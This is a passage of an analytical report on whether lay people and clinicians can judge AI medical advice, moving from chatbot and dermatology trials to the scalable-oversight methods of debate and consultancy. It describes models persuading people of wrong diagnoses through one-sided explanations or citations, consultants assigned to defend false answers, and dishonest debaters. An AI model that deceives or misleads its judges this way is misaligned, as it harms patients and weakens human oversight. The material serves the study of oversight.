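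The first loss arose because the models had only the information participants gave them. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message lacked information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

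One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain but not its location or frequency, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Without those details, which point towards gallstones, the model suggested indigestion. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the reporter that it takes a lot of experience to work out which parts of a case to give the chatbot.

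In two conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the two messages were so similar, but NICE tells clinicians to ask about sudden onset, and a doctor would also react to it. The advice to lie down was still bad, since the symptoms both participants described can also mean meningitis.

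This situation reverses the information gap, since the judge has evidence that the AI lacks. A knowledge gap causes it, because she leaves out evidence that she doesn't know is important. The error is then harder to catch, because the reply fits everything she typed and comparing it with her message reveals nothing wrong. To find the mistake, she would have to ask herself which of the facts she left out could change the answer. The brother in the constructed headache case at least had a complete record in front of him.

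Participants lost the rest of the relevant conditions when they chose between the models' suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the 34% or so expected from choosing at random among the models' suggestions. This is the closest the trial comes to measuring how well lay people can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, and the result is nearly as low as in Shekar and colleagues' study. The comparison with chance is rough, though, because participants could also list conditions that no model had mentioned, and they had to remember the suggestions as well as assess them.

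Both the models and the participants were at fault. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added incorrect ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model centered its reply on an incidental phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. Two participants treated the model like a person when justifying their choices, one of them saying that it "seemed pretty confident".

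A few participants checked the model's answers well. One held back some of the symptoms and later used them to test the conditions the model had proposed. This is a sensible method for someone with no medical training, because a correct diagnosis should also fit facts the AI hasn't been given. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms in the scenario about renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, another participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Catching that mistake required knowing the symptoms, which the scenario had given the participant.

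Some medical training may make a language model much more useful. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases and the task differed from those in the Oxford trial, so training may not be the whole explanation. But medical students know which findings to give the model, and can recognise when a disease it names fits those findings.

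### Would newer models change the result?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that the company had phased out the version used in the study and that today's models are significantly better at answering health questions. The company based this on internal data, which also showed that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

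Greater medical knowledge alone would do little to help people name the right condition, because the old models already named it in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts. It could help more with the course of action, which the models got right only 56.3% of the time. The increase in follow-up questions is more promising, because it can bring out facts that people leave out. Bean similarly asked whether users should be responsible for knowing which symptoms to highlight. A model that asked "Did the headache come on suddenly?" would probably have given both haemorrhage participants the same advice. People would still have to choose between a model's suggestions, although the model could make this easier by putting the most likely or most dangerous condition first and explaining why.

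A GP who worked on the trial responded to the objection about old models in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that studies of newer versions in triage suggest the same problems remain. The article doesn't identify those studies. As of early October 2026, no repeat of the trial with lay users and 2026 models was known. Neither OpenAI's internal figures nor the GP's unnamed studies are enough to show whether newer models have closed the gap.

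Simulating patients isn't an adequate substitute for repeating the study with real people. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and talk to the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well it worked.

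Invented scenarios have a drawback too. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain can say where it hurts without having to remember a written description, but may also be frightened or slow to mention something embarrassing.

### Trust, choice and the faulty step

Shekar and colleagues relied on what people said about an answer, including whether they would follow it, as did Denecke and Gabarron. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, reports that experiments on symptom assessment largely measure people's intentions rather than their observed behaviour.

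Lay people's stated trust, like the nurses', only partly predicts what they do. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people in Britain to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care for a patient in a written case. Participants then read advice from o3, an OpenAI model released after the Oxford trial, and chose again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice. Among these participants, trust in the advice had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to it, accounting for about 12% of the variation. General willingness to trust technology was almost unrelated to switching, with a correlation of 0.07. The study counted any switch towards the AI's advice as reliance, whether or not the advice was right, so the measure doesn't show how well participants judged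 the advice.

The Oxford trial scored people's choices against doctors' answers, but a correct choice doesn't necessarily show that a participant judged the AI's reply well. Someone who saw "subarachnoid haemorrhage" in a reply and chose to go to hospital may simply have picked the most frightening condition it mentioned.

None of these researchers asked lay people to find a false step in an argument. Denecke and Gabarron came closest, by asking participants in an optional question what had made them trust or distrust each reply. They had two language models sort the comments into themes, without a human check. The themes included a preference for real doctors, a wish for follow-up questions and a dislike of words such as "probably". These are reasons to be wary of chatbots in general and would apply equally to a correct reply.

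The AI answers gave participants little reasoning to examine. Those in Shekar and colleagues' experiments averaged just over 40 words, and the two wrong replies that Denecke and Gabarron quote are shorter. The argument about the 14-hour scan has five steps, four of which are reasonable or at least defensible. To test whether lay people can check it, a study would have to show them all five steps, ask which one fails, and include sound arguments of the same length. It would also have to allow for the possibility that the extra explanation makes people more likely to defer to the AI.

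## What an explanation does to the judge

An explanation gives a lay judge something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by showing people an AI's predictions with different kinds of explanation. Written reasons from a language model helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under another title.

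### Sorting moles with an AI's help

In the first of two experiments, 623 adults with no medical background looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first read a guide to recognising melanoma by the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, irregular border, several colours, large diameter and evolution over time) and tried practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 12 images drawn from a pool with equal numbers of melanomas and moles.

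The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained for the task. They chose the images so that it was right about exactly ten of each participant's 12, or 83.3%, which is close to its real accuracy. They didn't alter any predictions, so the two wrong ones were the classifier's own mistakes. Every participant saw its predictions, in one of four forms:

- the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it, with no explanation;
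- a heat map of the areas of the image that contributed most to the prediction;
- three similar images with the same label as the prediction;
- written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. The human-first groups answered on their own, saw the prediction and answered again. The AI-first groups saw the prediction along with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden.

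In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with six years of experience on average, and 320 medical students did a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image instead of choosing between two. The AI was right on roughly 79% of the images.

### Larger gains and larger losses

Lay participants classified 69.7% of images correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI. They would have scored 83.3% by accepting every AI prediction. Almost all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI mostly helped people avoid mistaking moles for cancer, and did little to help them find cancers they would have missed.

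The average doesn't show the large difference between right and wrong predictions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support added to or subtracted from lay people's accuracy. The last column is calculated from the two columns before the overall change.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall change | AI accuracy below which it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
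| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The overall change is an average of the gain and the loss, weighted by how often the AI was right. For written reasons, 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 gives about 7.6 points, which agrees with the 7.7 that Xu and colleagues report. If the AI is right with probability p and the two effects stay the same, the overall change is

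13.4p − 21.1(1 − p).

This is zero when p = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. With a less accurate AI, lay people would do better on their own.

The threshold is almost the same for all four kinds of support, because written reasons made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large as a bare prediction did. This would happen if the reasons made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when to. On a two-choice task, a participant must disagree with the AI to be right about an image it got wrong, so the 21.1-point loss is also a fall in the catch rate. The discrimination index, which separates checking from deferring, fell by about 0.08 with written reasons and 0.06 with a bare prediction. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the written reasons, although they lowered the catch rate most.

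The 61% threshold is a rough guide. People might rely less on an AI that they had seen fail often, which would reduce both effects. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Half of the images in the experiment showed melanomas, whereas most moles that people worry about are harmless. But AI systems can fall below 61% on harder tasks. The classifier for the physicians' experiment had a balanced accuracy (its average across conditions) of 47.8% on the four main diseases, and the researchers selected images to raise its expected accuracy to 79%.

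There is moderate statistical evidence that written reasons have a larger effect than a bare prediction. The gap between the effect of a right prediction and the effect of a wrong one was 11.3 points wider with written reasons than with a bare prediction (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither the larger gain from right predictions nor the larger loss from wrong ones was statistically significant when tested separately. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, so the estimates of the loss come from a sixth of the decisions.

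Xu and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons still improved lay people's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or poor similar images did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported for MIT that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. That claim goes further than the paper's comparisons, which were between written reasons and the other formats. Those comparisons suggest that lay people had trouble telling good reasons from bad ones, but they don't establish that bad reasons were more convincing.

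Participants also couldn't rely much on their confidence to tell when they were mistaken. When the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy less closely among participants who had read written reasons than among those who had seen the other formats.

### A wrong explanation made of real features

In one case, the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, as a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label by citing the mole's symmetry, colour and border, including that "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

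A participant could check the explanation against the photograph and see that the halves differed, but this would confirm only that the mole was asymmetric. The strength of this evidence for melanoma depends on how much more often melanomas are asymmetric than harmless moles are, and dysplastic moles are often asymmetric too. The explanation leaves out this comparison, and a lay judge is unlikely to know that she needs it. Step 2 of the headache argument, on vomiting and sensitivity to light, has the same weakness.

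The ABCDE guide may have made the explanation more persuasive. GPT-4V applied the same rule that participants had just learned, so its reasons would have seemed to agree with an independent source. The rule is useful, but people who know only the rule can't recognise the exceptions to it. Participants also couldn't check one of its criteria, evolution over time, from a single photograph, though someone looking at their own mole might know whether it had changed.

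GPT-4V rarely invented features in its explanations. More often, it cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change how a person sees an ambiguous edge, so that the image seems to confirm the explanation. If so, looking at the image again won't always correct the mistake.

These explanations were one-sided partly because of how the researchers produced them. The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave its label to GPT-4V and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person. They asked only for a short list of criteria that GPT-4V was certain about. They didn't ask whether the diagnosis was right or which features counted against it. The explanations therefore supported the classifier's diagnosis without describing how the classifier had reached it.

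Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A chatbot that makes its own diagnosis might notice the contrary features and express doubt, which would make its explanation less misleading. The team also collected its data between March and September 2024 using GPT-4V, which is now an old model. The experiment is still a good test of what happens when a language model defends an answer whether or not it is right. Consultancy works the same way, except that the judge can ask questions.

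### Evidence for a lay person, a claim to test for a physician

An expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence for the diagnosis. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, made this point in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

A dermatologist who reads in an AI's explanation that a mole is asymmetric can test the explanation by asking whether a dysplastic nevus would look the same. A lay judge who has no other diagnosis in mind is more likely to take the asymmetry as a reason to believe the AI. The explanation gives the lay judge new information, but she still depends on the AI to tell her what that information means.

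The physicians' results fit this account in several ways. On their own, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and its wrong predictions made little difference to their accuracy, whichever type of explanation it gave. A bare prediction helped them most (25.8 points) and written reasons helped least (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without the AI (0.08).

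But the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues caution that the lay and physician results are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. Physicians also had much less accuracy to lose. If the images that the AI got wrong were about as hard as the others, wrong predictions could lower physicians' accuracy by at most 11.5 points, compared with 69.7 for lay people. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would count as unaffected, even though she had deferred to the AI.

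The two groups also read different explanations. GPT-4V wrote for a lay person in the first experiment and for a medical expert in the second, so the study doesn't show how physicians would respond to the lay version.

The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave right answers only where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were also less likely to be deferential.

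This is the study's best evidence that expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes, but the definition of deference doesn't fully separate deferring from lack of skill. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and entered a different wrong one would still count as deferential. So would some lay people who ignored the AI, because someone who is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of being wrong about both images the AI got wrong. A better measure would be how often people changed their answer to match a wrong prediction.

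The same problem affects another finding. Before seeing the AI, deferential lay participants were right about 65.8% of images, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. This is plausible, but the definition of deferential guarantees some of the difference, because more skilled people are more likely to be right about at least one image the AI got wrong.

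Resisting an AI's advice also leads to mistakes when the AI is right. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

### When the AI answers first

People who saw the AI's prediction before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, in the group that read written reasons. According to Columbia DBMI, the researchers hadn't expected such a clear effect in experienced clinicians.

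The physicians' figure is uncertain because only 153 physicians were spread across eight conditions. Each condition had about 19 people, so a difference of 19 points amounts to roughly four physicians. The direction of the difference still makes sense. A physician who has already committed to a diagnosis notices when the AI disagrees with her. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may look for signs in the image that support it and never form an alternative.

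Seeing the AI first or second made no clear difference to the final accuracy of either lay people or physicians. But Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, seeing it first led to worse outcomes in both groups. Both findings can be true because deferring more to an AI that is right about 80% of the time brings gains as well as losses. A hospital that compared only average accuracy could miss that its doctors caught fewer errors when they saw the AI first. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, AI support improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

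Answering first could therefore be a useful safeguard, but these results don't show how well it would protect a lay person whose first answer is little better than a guess.

### Do other studies find that expertise protects doctors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Some of the clearest evidence that experience reduces this bias but doesn't remove it comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

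| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy started much higher than that of the physicians in the skin study, and much of it was lost. This makes it more likely that the physicians' low starting accuracy explains some of their apparent resistance. But the mammogram study was a simulation that deliberately built up trust, so the effect may be a different size in a hospital.

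A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used a language model. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

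Physicians who saw only unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who saw some flawed ones. Their overall diagnostic reasoning scores, which also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps, were 84.9% and 73.3%. The second group saw flawed recommendations in only half of its cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap in correct first diagnoses was about 29 percentage points on the cases with flawed recommendations.

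The training didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the help that good advice gave the other physicians. The trial therefore can't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. These findings are consistent with Xu and colleagues' gradient of expertise, but they imply that a specialist has an advantage mainly in her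 own field, so a clinician who reviews work outside her field may be closer to a lay judge than her qualifications suggest.

Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The result was more favourable in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists used an AI with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Specialists can evidently benefit somewhat from explanations, but the average gain of 2.8 points could come from catching more of the AI's mistakes or just from following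 more of its correct answers.

A citation, unlike an explanation, gives doctors a source they can read for themselves, but in one study they were still more likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when it came with a supporting citation. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer medical questions with and without the model, and asked them whether each source it cited supported its answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When physicians disagreed with the model and it was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When it was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one.

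If these rates stand in for accepting right answers and catching wrong ones, the discrimination index fell from 0.26 to 0.12. With supporting citations, physicians were much more willing to change their minds but somewhat worse at telling when they should. The citations may not have caused all of this, because the physicians decided which sources counted as supporting. Someone who already finds an answer convincing may read its source more generously. To find out, researchers would have to assign the citations at random and have independent experts judge whether they support the answer.

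## Debate and consultancy, and what they achieve when the judge cannot see the evidence

The written reasons in the skin experiment supported whatever label the classifier had chosen, and nobody argued for the other label. Debate adds an opponent who wins by finding what the first argument left out. Consultancy keeps a single advocate but lets the judge ask it questions. The main early experiments compared the two methods on science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Anyone who reads such a story can answer questions about it, so these judges lacked access to the text but needed no special expertise.

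### How the two protocols work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards an agent only for winning. After training, the system could answer questions without holding a debate each time.

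Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned this into a detailed procedure, at first with people as the debaters:

1. The judge reads a question and two possible answers, one of them right, and records how likely each seems.
2. Each debater has read the story and receives one of the answers to defend, at random.
3. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
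4. The judge comments or asks questions and updates her probabilities. Debater A replies, then debater B. She reads the two replies together, so she can't guess who is lying from how long each one took.
5. After each round, the judge either ends the debate or pays a small penalty to continue.

A speech can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the story. The software highlights the quotations so the judge knows they are genuine.

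The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times she continues. After continuing twice, she scores about −0.25 if she is 90% sure of the right answer and about −3.4 if she is 90% sure of the wrong one. Answering 50% at the start scores −1, so a confident mistake scores far lower than admitting doubt. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, and so gains by persuading her whether or not the answer is right.

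In consultancy, the judge sees the same two answers but hears from only one expert, who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge stops. The consultant can write twice as much as a debater, so the judge has about as much to read per round as in debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words each. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round. Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could comment or ask questions between rounds.

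### Why the consultant defends a random answer

Consultancy stands in for training on human approval, which can reward a model for sounding right even when it is wrong. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of this, because the consultant deliberately seeks approval for a wrong answer half of the time. Assigning the consultant's answer at random also means that the judge starts with even odds, as in debate.

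*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls consultancy a likely weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A real system would normally give the answer it rated most likely, and a judge who deferred to a good system would usually be right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also argues that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

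*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the AI choose its answer, while training it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiment, objected that non-experts struggle to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one of them might accept it, whereas in a debate she would see both and could choose only one.

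Forcing the consultant to lie can also make consultancy look better than it should, if the consultant is a bad liar. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges picked the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers partly because they found that models often conceded when they had a wrong answer to defend. A consultancy score therefore depends heavily on how well the consultant lies, and a developer can't assume that a future model will lie as badly as GPT-4 did.

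### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with two agents recommending a holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply narrows the dispute, and the debate ends when neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

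In their mathematical version, an agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't count them all, but the agent must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge can check that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and the opponent points out which. After about 20 rounds of halving, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

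Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to problems in the class NP. With perfectly played debate, she can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and say that each setting has to be tested to see whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

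The argument assumes that the judge can settle the last disputed claim correctly. It also assumes that she keeps listening after she feels sure, because a judge who stopped at "Bali is warmer" would never hear about the passport. Finally, it assumes that the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

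Their own experiment met the last condition. The judge was an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed to influence its answer by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The honest debater also has to be able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original theory let the honest side use exponentially many computing steps, which no real system could do on a large problem. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps (a polynomial number), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate, also threaten debate.

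### The 14-hour scan as a debate

The headache case shows what a lay judge could do with this protocol. The debate below is invented, but it uses the real medical figures given earlier.

If the debaters argued over whether the patient has migraine or a haemorrhage, the one who exposed the false step would be defending haemorrhage, which is probably the wrong diagnosis. A better question is whether the normal scan rules out a bleed.

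The debater for "yes" quotes the radiologist's report that the scan shows no blood, and adds that the patient is alert and has a history of migraine. The debater for "no" quotes two other lines from the record, which show that the headache began at six in the morning and the scan took place at eight in the evening, then cites NICE's advice to consider a lumbar puncture if a normal scan was done more than six hours after onset.

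The "yes" side replies that CT found 16 of the 17 bleeds in British patients scanned after 12 to 18 hours, which left about a 0.3% chance of a bleed after a normal scan. The "no" side answers that 17 bleeds are too few to be sure, because the scan's true sensitivity could be as low as 75%, and that even a 0.3% chance isn't zero.

| Claim | What a lay judge can settle by looking | What she has to trust |
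|---|---|---|
| The scan came 14 hours after the headache began | The two times in the record | That someone recorded them correctly |
| NICE advises considering a lumbar puncture | The wording of the guideline | That it is current and applies to this patient |
| CT found 16 of 17 bleeds | The figures in the study | That those patients resembled this one |
| The true sensitivity could be 75% | The confidence interval in the study | What the interval means and how much it matters |
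| Blood becomes harder to see as hours pass | Nothing in the record | The medical explanation |

The lay judge should reach the right verdict, because the "yes" side's own figure leaves some chance of a bleed. Earlier, the patient's brother had the times in front of him but didn't know they mattered. An opponent with a reason to attack step 4 would tell him why they mattered and point him to a source other than the AI.

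But the debate could easily go worse for him. The "yes" side might claim that modern scanners have made the six-hour rule out of date, and he couldn't check that against the record. The verdict also doesn't settle whether the patient should have the lumbar puncture, since two honest doctors could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about that.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

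The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right answer or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers, who could view the story for 90 seconds, chose between the two answers. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and both sides' quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

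The workers were most accurate with quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. Those who said they had read the quotations did better than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

Because the two arguments included no rebuttals, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain. When the rules only mildly encouraged abstaining, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time without the arguments, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% with both rounds. These differences were not statistically significant.

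In both experiments the judges had some access to the story, and even the comparison group saw quotations from both sides. The results therefore suggest that arguments add little for someone who already has the best evidence from each side. They don't show whether debate would help a judge who would otherwise see no evidence, or only one side's.

### Human debaters, then model debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection Parrish and colleagues had used. Michael and colleagues kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all got right with unlimited time.

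Khan and colleagues used the same collection with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. They kept 21 of the 30 human judges a company had recruited for them, choosing after training based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The table also includes a separate test in which GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

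| Experts | Judges | Direct judgement | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In direct judgement, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues tested people this way on a different set of questions, so the 60% is only a rough comparison.

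When half of the answers are wrong, the discrimination index is twice the accuracy minus one. Debate raised this index from 0.48 to 0.68 with human experts, and from 0.56 to 0.76 with GPT-4-Turbo and human judges. The equal gains are encouraging because the debaters, judges and rules were different. The result with human experts is statistically weaker (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

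Most of the difference came from dishonest consultants. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, and in 74% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist. In the headache case, a consultant could defend the normal scan without mentioning when it was done.

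The opponent seems to help judges in a way that more quotations alone do not. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than a pair of debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

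Even so, debate judges made avoidable mistakes. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Both percentages come from only about 25 debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, 67% of the wrong debate verdicts involved poor quotations from the honest debater.

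Letting human judges ask questions during a debate made no difference to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers counted only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, which left 65% of the questions. A hospital could use a similar rule to decide which cases a clinician should review, although some confident verdicts would still be wrong.

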